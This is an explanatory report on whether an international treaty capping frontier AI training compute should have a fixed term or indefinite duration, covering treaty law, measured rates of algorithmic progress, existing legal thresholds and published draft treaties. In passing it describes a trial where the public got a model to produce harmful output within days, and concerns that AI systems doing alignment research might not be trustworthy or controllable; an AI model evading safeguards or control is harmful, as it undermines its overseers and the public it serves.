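# Fixed Term or Indefinite Duration for an International AI Agreement

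## What a treaty's duration clause decides

An international agreement on advanced AI would be a treaty in which states restrict the development of the most capable systems, known as frontier AI. No such treaty exists, but researchers have published proposals for one. A simple treaty could cap the computation that anyone may use to train a model. The states negotiating it would have to decide how long the cap lasts. They could have it expire after, say, five years unless they renew it, or give it no end date and amend it as the technology changes.

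A treaty with a fixed term ends after a set period unless the parties (the states that have accepted it) extend it. Lawyers often call the clause that sets the period a sunset clause. A treaty of indefinite duration has no end date and stays in force until the parties end it or leave it.

Finke (2026) remarks in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that researchers have paid little attention to how an AI agreement would end, because their early work focused on the restrictions. Finke distinguishes an agreement that ends because it has achieved its purpose from one that a state wants to leave while the purpose is still unmet. Negotiators should make the first outcome more likely than the second. An end date alone does not do that, because the date arrives whether or not anyone has made AI safer.

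### What the cap would count

A compute threshold is a limit, or a trigger for reporting, based on the number of calculations a developer uses to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total for a training run is the number of chips times the calculations each chip performs per second times the number of seconds. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ calculations per second for 100 days use about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under a cap of 10²⁶. An inspector can estimate this figure from the chips and the time, without judging what the finished model can do. But because the figure doesn't measure capability, a fixed cap weakens every year with algorithmic progress, as better training methods reach the same capability with less computation. If, for illustration, methods halved the necessary computation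 each year, then after five years a developer could stay under the old cap and still build a model that would have taken 32 times as much computation at the start. For this reason Finke expects AI to keep improving even under a cap lower than the amounts developers commonly use.

### Five rules that negotiators have to write

Suppose ten states bring a treaty with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP into force on 1 January 2028. The treaty will need rules on at least five matters, and the choice between a fixed term and indefinite duration settles only when the treaty ends. The text can set an end date, such as 31 December 2032, name an event that ends the treaty, such as an expert panel finding that larger models have become safe to train, or specify no end.

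If a treaty has an end date, someone must have the power to change that date. Extension by mutual consent requires all ten parties to agree, so any one of them can stop the cap from continuing. A simple majority rule would require six votes. Under automatic rollover, the treaty continues for a further period unless a party, or a stated number of parties, objects in time.

The default rule determines whether the treaty lapses, continues or tightens if the parties reach no decision by the deadline. It can matter more than the deadline itself. Suppose that in 2032 seven of the ten states want to keep the cap, three do not, and the talks fail. If extension needs everyone's consent and the default is lapse, the cap ends on 1 January 2033 even though seven governments want to keep it. If the cap continues unless six states object, the three are too few to end it. The treaty could also cut the cap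 to a tenth of its old level whenever talks fail, which would give the three a strong reason to settle.

The number may need to change while the treaty is in force. A full amendment typically has to go through each state's own approval process, as the treaty did. A technical adjustment is a lighter procedure for changing numbers, lists and definitions, such as a vote at the parties' annual meeting. An expiry date also gives the parties a chance to revise the number, but it puts the inspections and reporting duties up for renewal at the same time.

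One state may want to leave a treaty while the others stay. A withdrawal clause lets it do so after giving notice, often only if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. Finke cites two examples, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. Both require the departing state to disclose the events that led it to leave. Such departures can be contentious. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty as legitimate.

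Negotiators can combine these rules in almost any way. An indefinite treaty that any party may leave on three months' notice binds its parties less tightly than a five-year treaty that does not allow withdrawal.

### What the law supplies when the text has no rule

Where negotiators leave a gap, the fallback rules are those of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty on how states make, change and end treaties. (The United States signed it and never ratified it, but accepts many of its rules as customary law.)

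Under Article 54, the ordinary ways to end a treaty or withdraw from it are by following the treaty's own terms or, at any time, by consent of all the parties. If the ten states had set no end date and concluded in 2030 that their cap had become pointless, they could end the treaty that year if all ten agreed. If one refused, the treaty would stay in force, and the other nine would have to look for a withdrawal clause.

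Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision on termination or withdrawal. A state may not withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and even then it must give at least twelve months' notice. A government that announced in March 2030 that it would leave the cap in April would therefore have no right to do so. Even if the record of the negotiations, for instance, showed that the parties meant to allow withdrawal, the government would have to respect the cap until March 2031.

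A fixed-term treaty can bind a state more tightly during its term than an open-ended one would. An end date is itself a provision on termination, so on a plain reading Article 56 does not cover a five-year treaty without a withdrawal clause. A party that wanted to leave in the second year could not claim an implied right to withdraw on notice. It would need the consent of all the other parties or one of the Convention's exceptional grounds, such as a material breach by another party.

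Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances, is a poor remedy for limits that have become outdated. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. Finke's example for AI is a state outside the agreement that gains a realistic chance of building more advanced systems than the members. That would plainly alter the bargain, but negotiators of an AI treaty would almost certainly discuss the possibility, so a party could hardly call it unforeseen. Algorithmic progress is also expected, and although it can make a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP less effective, the parties' obligation under the cap stays the same. A government invoking Article 62 would also have to notify the other parties and,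 except in special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If any party objected, the government would have to seek a peaceful settlement.

Under Article 40 of the Convention, an amendment to a treaty among several states does not bind a party that declines it, unless the treaty has its own rule for amendments. If the ten states voted to lower their cap to 10²⁵ FLOP and two refused, eight would be bound by the new cap and two by the old one.

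### AI diplomacy in December 2026

The consent of the United States and China would matter most to any cap. Finke, relying on a 2026 estimate, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House announced the dialogue after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a bilateral channel for incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same two items but uses the term artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear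 which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). There was also talk of joint guardrails, which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported as an agreement, though Trump gave no details. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne,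 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

None of this sets a cap, so nobody has yet had to write a duration clause for one. In trade, the two governments already have an agreement with an end date, as BigGo Finance reported that they agreed in Shenzhen to maintain a truce that expires in January 2027. No state has ever had to renew, amend or leave a limit on frontier AI, so evidence about duration clauses has to come from arms control, sanctions and environmental treaties, each of which is only partly comparable.

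### The one binding AI treaty

The only legally binding treaty on AI in general is a framework convention that the Council of Europe opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is meant to keep the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The convention's final clauses show how much a treaty's duration can differ from how firmly it binds its parties.

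The treaty is not yet in force. The Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

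The convention's final clauses contain no end date. Any party may leave, or "denounce", the convention at any time without giving a reason. Its departure takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed from receipt of its notice, so a state whose notice arrived on 10 January would be out on 1 May. Amending the convention is far harder. The Committee of Ministers, on which the member governments sit, must approve the text, and the change comes into force thirty days after every party has accepted it, so a single government can block it indefinitely.

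The parties can accept such a rigid amendment rule because the convention contains no numerical limits that could become outdated. The Council of Europe's summary says the convention is technology-neutral "in order to stand the test of time". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, counted this flexibility as a strength but expected the exemptions for most private-sector activity and for national security to limit what the treaty achieves. The convention also excludes national defence. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it would not cover much of the training of a frontier model. States that wanted to cap training would have to set limits that could become outdated.

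### Stale limits and silent exits

Suppose the ten states had copied that amendment rule into a treaty with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. A single refusal would keep the cap there for as long as the treaty ran. The cap would become too loose as developers learned to get more out of each calculation. It could also become too strict if safety research made larger models harmless, and the same refusal would then keep everyone from their benefits. How soon a cap becomes outdated depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers have measured in several ways.

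A fixed term forces the parties to renegotiate before the treaty's numerical limit is too old. It also gives a powerful state that has tired of the limit an easy way out. The state can exit by non-renewal, withholding its agreement to an extension without ever announcing a withdrawal. Finke assumes that the great powers could not physically halt one another's AI development, so their main reason to comply would be the damage to their reputation from a violation, but a state that lets the treaty expire has not violated it. Because companies also know the expiry date in advance, Finke expects developers who are confident that the parties will not renew to spend the last part of the term preparing for a larger effort. Finke also expects interest groups to concentrate their pressure on the renewal decision.

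A shorter term helps keep the treaty's cap up to date but also makes it easier for a state to leave quietly by not renewing. If renewal requires mutual consent, a reluctant state has two chances in ten years to let the cap lapse under a five-year term, and five under a two-year term.

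## Measurements of how fast AI thresholds go out of date

An agreement needs a shorter term to keep its cap current if the cap goes out of date quickly. One cause is algorithmic progress. Chips also become cheaper and more plentiful, so more developers can afford any given amount of computation. Developers can also add capability after the main training run, or let a finished model compute for longer on each question, and a limit on training may not count either. Most of the measurements come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models and the computation used to train them.

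### Algorithmic progress

The standard figure is that the computation needed to get the same result from a language model falls threefold each year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The paper covered only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It left out post-training, in which developers refine the model with feedback and practice problems.

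Newer estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached the score with less computation than any model before them. On the median line, the computation needed falls sixteenfold a year. An average weighted by the author's own judgement gives nearly sixtyfold.

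In MIRI's study, Qwen3-30B-A3B used roughly a tenth of the training computation of Qwen2.5-72B, which came out about seven and a half months earlier, and scored higher. The study's trend lines are noisy because only two to eight models define each one. One line implied that the computation needed to reach a given score fell about 30,000-fold a year, and another implied about twofold. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind. The study's overall guess for the following year was a twentyfold reduction, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

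MIRI measured "catch-up", the time it takes other developers to match a capability with less computation after one developer first reaches it. This is close to the process that makes a cap on computation less restrictive over time, but followers often catch up by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. If every state observed the cap, nobody would be training stronger models to copy, and developers could distil only from models that existed at signing. Progress beyond that level would depend on new methods and better data, which are harder to measure.

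*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. It treats a model's capability as a constant times the logarithm of its training computation, plus a term for the quality of its algorithms. The researchers estimated the constant from families of related models of different sizes, then solved for the quality term in other models and tracked its growth. Depending on the family used, the estimated reduction ranges from none to fiftyfold a year. For the models with the best algorithms at each date, the central estimate is about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. MIRI's author objected that the calculation relies on twelve models from three generations of Llama, Meta's model series.

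*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a lower rate from the falling price of running open-weight models. Anyone can offer these models as a service, so competition should keep their price close to cost. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the paper finds a rate of about threefold a year. However, this figure describes the computation needed to use a model, which a training cap does not limit.

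Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, reviewed the published estimates in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess was that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting all training computation, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The interval is wide because developers often do not publish how much computation they used, benchmarks become too easy to track progress for long, and the statistical methods rest on doubtful assumptions. For example, one of Ho's own papers assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any moment. Parker Whitfill argued that without this assumption the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Tenfold is the best single figure available for drafting a treaty, but the treaty would also have to work at twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report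 2026* still used a range of two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study.

A cap on computation might slow the progress that makes it out of date. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares old and new model designs trained at a range of sizes and finds that most of the efficiency gains grow with scale. According to Ho's review, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Improvements that help equally at every size made up about a tenth of the total gain at 2023 levels of computation.

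If that pattern holds, developers who cannot enlarge their training runs will miss most of the gain. In a model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), capabilities eventually level off once training computation stops growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a rough estimate that, at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months (a factor of 1.9 a year) instead of every 8. Nearly all of that gain came from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer.

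Negotiators should not rely on this effect, because nobody has measured algorithmic progress under a binding limit. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of a 10²⁴ cap, so applying their results to large training runs is extrapolation. Ho also notes that capabilities rose in the year before the review without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data. Researchers under a cap would also have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

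### Growth in computing power

The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November). This interval is far narrower than those for algorithmic progress, partly because the estimate doesn't require measuring capability. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

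Developers have bought more chips, bought better ones and run them for longer. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year, but Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, and longer runs are probably not worthwhile. Growth in training computation could then slow, unless developers use more chips to compensate.

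More and better chips make a forbidden run cheaper, though they do not change what a cap permits, since 10²⁴ FLOP is the same amount of computation on any chip. If the price trend continued for five years, the same run would cost about a seventh as much (1.49⁵ ≈ 7.3). With threefold algorithmic progress a year as well, the cost of reaching a given capability would fall about 1,800-fold. More developers could then afford a forbidden run, and they would need fewer chips, which are easier to hide. In the extreme case, where a single consumer graphics card was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, compute-based control would probably be infeasible (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). Growth in chips also leaves other parties less time to respond to a secret advance, which is the central effect in the formal model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026).

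Growth in computation affects reporting triggers more directly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) combines trends in investment, chip prices, the length of training runs and the number of new models. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in its data was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. The median projection was about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, compared with 61 by 2030 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. Notable models are those that meet criteria such as being highly cited or setting records.

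A regulator who wanted reports only from the few largest developers would therefore have to raise the reporting threshold every few years. By contrast, Barnett argues that the parties must lower a ban's threshold once better methods let developers train dangerous models below it. An agreement that banned the largest training runs and required reports on medium ones might have to lower the ban threshold while raising the reporting threshold.

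### Capability that a training cap does not count

No one has a reliable rate for the capability gains developers make after pre-training because, as Ho found, they publish too little about the computation involved. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, are estimated to have brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, around when reasoning models were on the rise. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

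*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training computation as an example of a measure that became less reliable. Early rules used it to identify the models that mattered, but post-training and computation at the time of use later became more important. Drafters can reduce the problem by counting all the computation a developer uses to build a model, including fine-tuning. This count would still miss computation at the time of use, which happens after training.

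McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much the computation a model uses when answering adds to its test scores. Working mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, they tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. They allowed each model ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and let it submit an answer many times. Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, kept rising well beyond the usual budget, but the extra tokens helped much less on some other benchmarks. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate each new generation's abilities by more than the last.

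Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives a hypothetical example of what this could mean for a cap. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that samples and reasons at length. That would loosen a cap a hundredfold, as much as two years of algorithmic progress at tenfold a year, but the user would have to pay for the extra computation at every use. Barnett adds that if dangerous uses need a great deal of this computation, they may be feasible only in large data centres that inspectors already monitor. However, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

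### What a 10²⁴ cap permits after two, five and ten years

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of that size one year after signing would achieve what took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at signing. After five years the factor is 3⁵, or 243, so a developer who obeys the cap could build what would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at signing, half the size of the Grok 4 run.

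The cap's equivalent at signing is 10²⁴ multiplied by the yearly factor once for each year that has passed. The table shows the result for the older threefold estimate, Ho's best guess of tenfold, and both ends of Ho's interval.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Equivalent after 2 years (FLOP) | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time until the cap is ten times looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
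| 2-fold (low end of Ho's interval) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold (older estimate) | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ | 10³⁴ | 1 year |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's interval) | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10³² | 9.8 × 10⁴⁰ | 7 months |

The largest figures come from compounding a yearly rate and are not forecasts. Ho illustrates this with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which Ho finds hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar. Better data and larger training runs probably account for much of the measured gain, and a cap would rule out the larger runs. The slower rows may therefore better describe progress under a cap.

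Even so, a five-year term would not keep the cap current. By the end of the term, the cap would be 32 times looser than at signing on the most favourable row of the table and 100,000 times looser on Ho's best guess. To keep it within a factor of ten of what they first agreed, the parties would have to revise it about every three years in the first case and every year in the second. They would have to revise it sooner if computation at the time of use also adds capability.

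### Capability tests as an alternative

Negotiators could instead define forbidden systems by what they can do, for example by their score on a test. A score threshold does not become more permissive as methods improve, but a test stops being useful once systems score near the maximum. When FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That took fourteen months, less than half the shortest fixed term one would normally expect in a treaty.

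SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix real software faults, failed for a different reason. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

If a treaty had banned any model that scores above 50% on Tier 4, the ban would mean the same thing today as in July 2025, although the test could no longer separate a model just above the threshold from one far beyond it. Contamination is a worse problem, because a high score may reflect memorized answers, and the ban would then catch the wrong models. Developers could also dispute the testing procedure behind any result, since McFadyen and colleagues showed how much scores depend on the token budget. The parties would have to agree on the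 procedure as well as the threshold, and update both.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a compute threshold remain the main limit, because tests cannot anticipate every danger, and that officials use tests to decide when to adjust it. This makes the threshold easier to justify at each revision, but the tests would still need regular replacement.

### Thresholds already written into law

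The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives the developer extra duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, which does not need the approval of the full Parliament. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Article 51(3), the relevant provision, has no formula for automatic updates. It also cites Erben and colleagues, who recommend raising the figure to 10²⁶ and adding a periodic review. In September 2026 Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force, although Grok 4's developers had already used fifty times as much compute.

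In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The order let the Secretary of Commerce revise this threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released the first model that Epoch AI placed above the threshold. The threshold was not yet out of date, and the power to revise it made no difference once a new president rejected the whole order.

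California's first attempt, SB 1047, also started at 10²⁶ FLOP and would have let a state agency revise the figure, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts for the state, criticised thresholds based on training computation alone more strongly than the draft had, and stressed the need to update thresholds. Newsom then signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of AI rules. SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change this definition, but the legislature decides whether to act on the advice.

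The European rule lets an official body change the number but sets no deadline, while the Californian rule sets a deadline but leaves the change to the legislature. A treaty with only the delegated power or only the deadline could keep an old figure for years. Heim and Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argue for revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. No legislature works that fast, and an international conference probably wouldn't either.

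The measurements cover numbers and tests, and do not show how fast a treaty's purpose, its register of chips or the right to inspect a data centre goes out of date. Barnett argues that governments need largely the same monitoring system to slow or steer AI development as to halt it, so inspectors would do much the same work under a cap of 10²³ FLOP as under one of 10²⁴. A technical adjustment could update the cap without requiring the parties to renew that system. If a new kind of AI needed very little computation, however, no revised number would make the cap effective again. The parties would then have a reason to reconsider the entire treaty, which they can do at a review without having agreed in advance that the treaty lapses if they fail to decide.

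## What drafters of AI agreements have proposed

Several drafters propose a quick procedure for changing the cap and a slow one for changing anything else. They disagree much more about when the agreement should end. The drafters are researchers and campaigners, and one group writes that it is not well versed in international law. Their clauses show what they think is necessary, which may be far from what governments would sign.

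The most complete text is by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who first published it in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require states to gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips in monitored facilities, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections.

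*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has much of the same wording but divides power among more states. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that anyone who builds superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) also proposed a ban on AI training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Finke recommends terms for an agreement without drafting its articles, as do Scholefield and colleagues.

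### How long the agreement would last

Article XV of the text by Scher and colleagues gives the agreement unlimited duration. They expect that a halt may need to last decades, and they want it to continue until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Signs of that might include years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. Other signs might be strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Article XV contains none of these tests. In practice the United States and China would have to agree that the danger had passed, because neither could loosen the cap without the other.

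The same authors considered a five-year halt. They think it might be much less risky than the current race but still too short, because nobody knows how difficult alignment is. Governments would also need years to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power. If these problems turned out to be easier than expected, leaders could end an unlimited agreement early.

Scher and colleagues doubt that AI systems could soon do enough alignment research to make a short halt sufficient. They argue that systems weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build, and that researchers might not be able to trust or control either. If Scher and colleagues are wrong, an indefinite agreement could deprive the world of years of benefits from better AI.

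Finke gives more weight to what would persuade states to join. Governments will probably revise their view of AI faster than their view of most other subjects, so they will want a plausible way out, and without one they are more likely to break the agreement. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that named specific conditions under which the whole treaty would end. The paper therefore compares possible conditions for loosening or ending the limits, using four criteria:

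- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether the parties have dealt with the risks, even when companies try to satisfy it cheaply.
- Verifiability is how clearly everyone can see that the condition has been met.
- Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom a state keeps to change its mind.
- Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for loosening or ending the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
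|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No recent cases of harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
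| A condition that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy as the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A fixed time limit therefore does worst on the most important criterion, and its only high ratings are on the two least important, verifiability and precedent. The ratings are one author's judgement and not entirely consistent. For example, Finke rates precedent for a treaty without any condition as low in the text but medium in the table.

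One reason for the low accuracy rating is Finke's warning that developers who expect no renewal would prepare for the expiry date. They could buy chips, build data centres and collect training data while the cap was in force, then start a very large training run the day it ended. The parties might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

Finke nevertheless recommends a five-year term, because a time-limited agreement can serve as a stopgap while the parties work out something better. During the five years they would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap that must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties accepted the conditions, the cap would rise in steps as developers and governments met them. Otherwise the parties could agree to a two-year extension.

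Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its parties first committed to research, then adopted binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, so Finke would have the limits apply from the start and leave only the conditions for loosening them until later.

The organisation would have a hard job. It might, for example, require that testers be unable to provoke a capable system into producing harmful output. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours on such a system, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

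Under Finke's proposal, the cap ends after five years unless the parties accept the conditions or the extension, even if they are deadlocked because nobody can tell when larger models would be safe. Finke wants the parties to agree because some will worry about AI more than others, and an organisation that decided alone might set conditions that were too lax or too strict. If unanimity seems unlikely, Finke would let a chosen subset of the parties decide. That would make deadlock rarer, but a deadlock would still end the cap. The parties could instead give the organisation five years to report and let the cap continue until they accept its conditions.

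Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty has no clause on duration, so it would run indefinitely. A future international agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. This is closer to Finke's idea of an accurate condition than any date would be, and it gives the decision to experts instead of governments. But the agency would not exist when the treaty came into force, and the parties would only promise to negotiate in good faith to create it.

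*Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a joint US-Chinese regime year by year until 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, when models reached the level of human geniuses, the two countries would pause for alignment research and then deploy millions of them. The plan assumes that governments have about ten years before someone could assemble large amounts of computing power without being tracked. If that is right, an agreement that relies on tracking chips will stop working after about a decade, whatever its duration clause. The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose are partly meant to postpone that moment.

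### Who could change the cap

The drafts differ widely on whether inspectors could lower the cap on training compute. For example, if tests in 2030 showed that models trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP had become dangerous, inspectors might want to cut the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP.

In the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the Technical Body would gather the evidence for revising the training cap. States would have to report every training run above 10²² FLOP, and the body could test the resulting models to learn what a given amount of computation achieves. Scher and colleagues expect some algorithmic progress even under their research restrictions, and they also want the body to watch for new ways of prompting that make an old model perform much better. The body could then revise the cap, but the United States and China would each have a veto.

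The body's Director-General could cut the cap immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the cut would expire after thirty days unless the Council approved it. If China approved and the United States refused, the cap would return to 10²⁴ on the thirty-first day. The agreement therefore contains a thirty-day sunset clause even though its own duration is unlimited. The draft has no rule on whether the Director-General could then order the same cut again.

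The draft is less clear about ordinary changes. Article III lets the Technical Body "propose" them, while Article XIV lets it make them subject to the Council's veto. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement follows Article XIV. If the Council cannot decide, the old cap stays in place if changes need approval, but the new cap applies if changes stand until vetoed. Negotiators would need to settle this, because an unchanged cap becomes looser in effect each year.

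Scher and colleagues count the need for consensus as a strength because it protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them. But requiring consensus also means that one member's veto can stop the Council from tightening a cap that algorithmic progress has made less effective.

The book's draft gives no state a veto over the cap. Its Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected for two years. If the Council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members are a quorum, so six votes could lower the cap against the wishes of both the United States and China. Emergency changes last thirty days, but a majority can make them permanent. These rules would make it easier to keep the cap up to date, but they would also give the leading AI states more reason to stay out. Scher and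 colleagues gave the United States and China control because they think no agreement is viable without them.

Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. They acknowledge that dangerous systems will need less computation over time, but do not specify how many votes are needed to change the cap. The future agency would have the power to change it. Until the agency existed, ordinary treaty law would apply, and a lower cap would bind only the states that accepted it.

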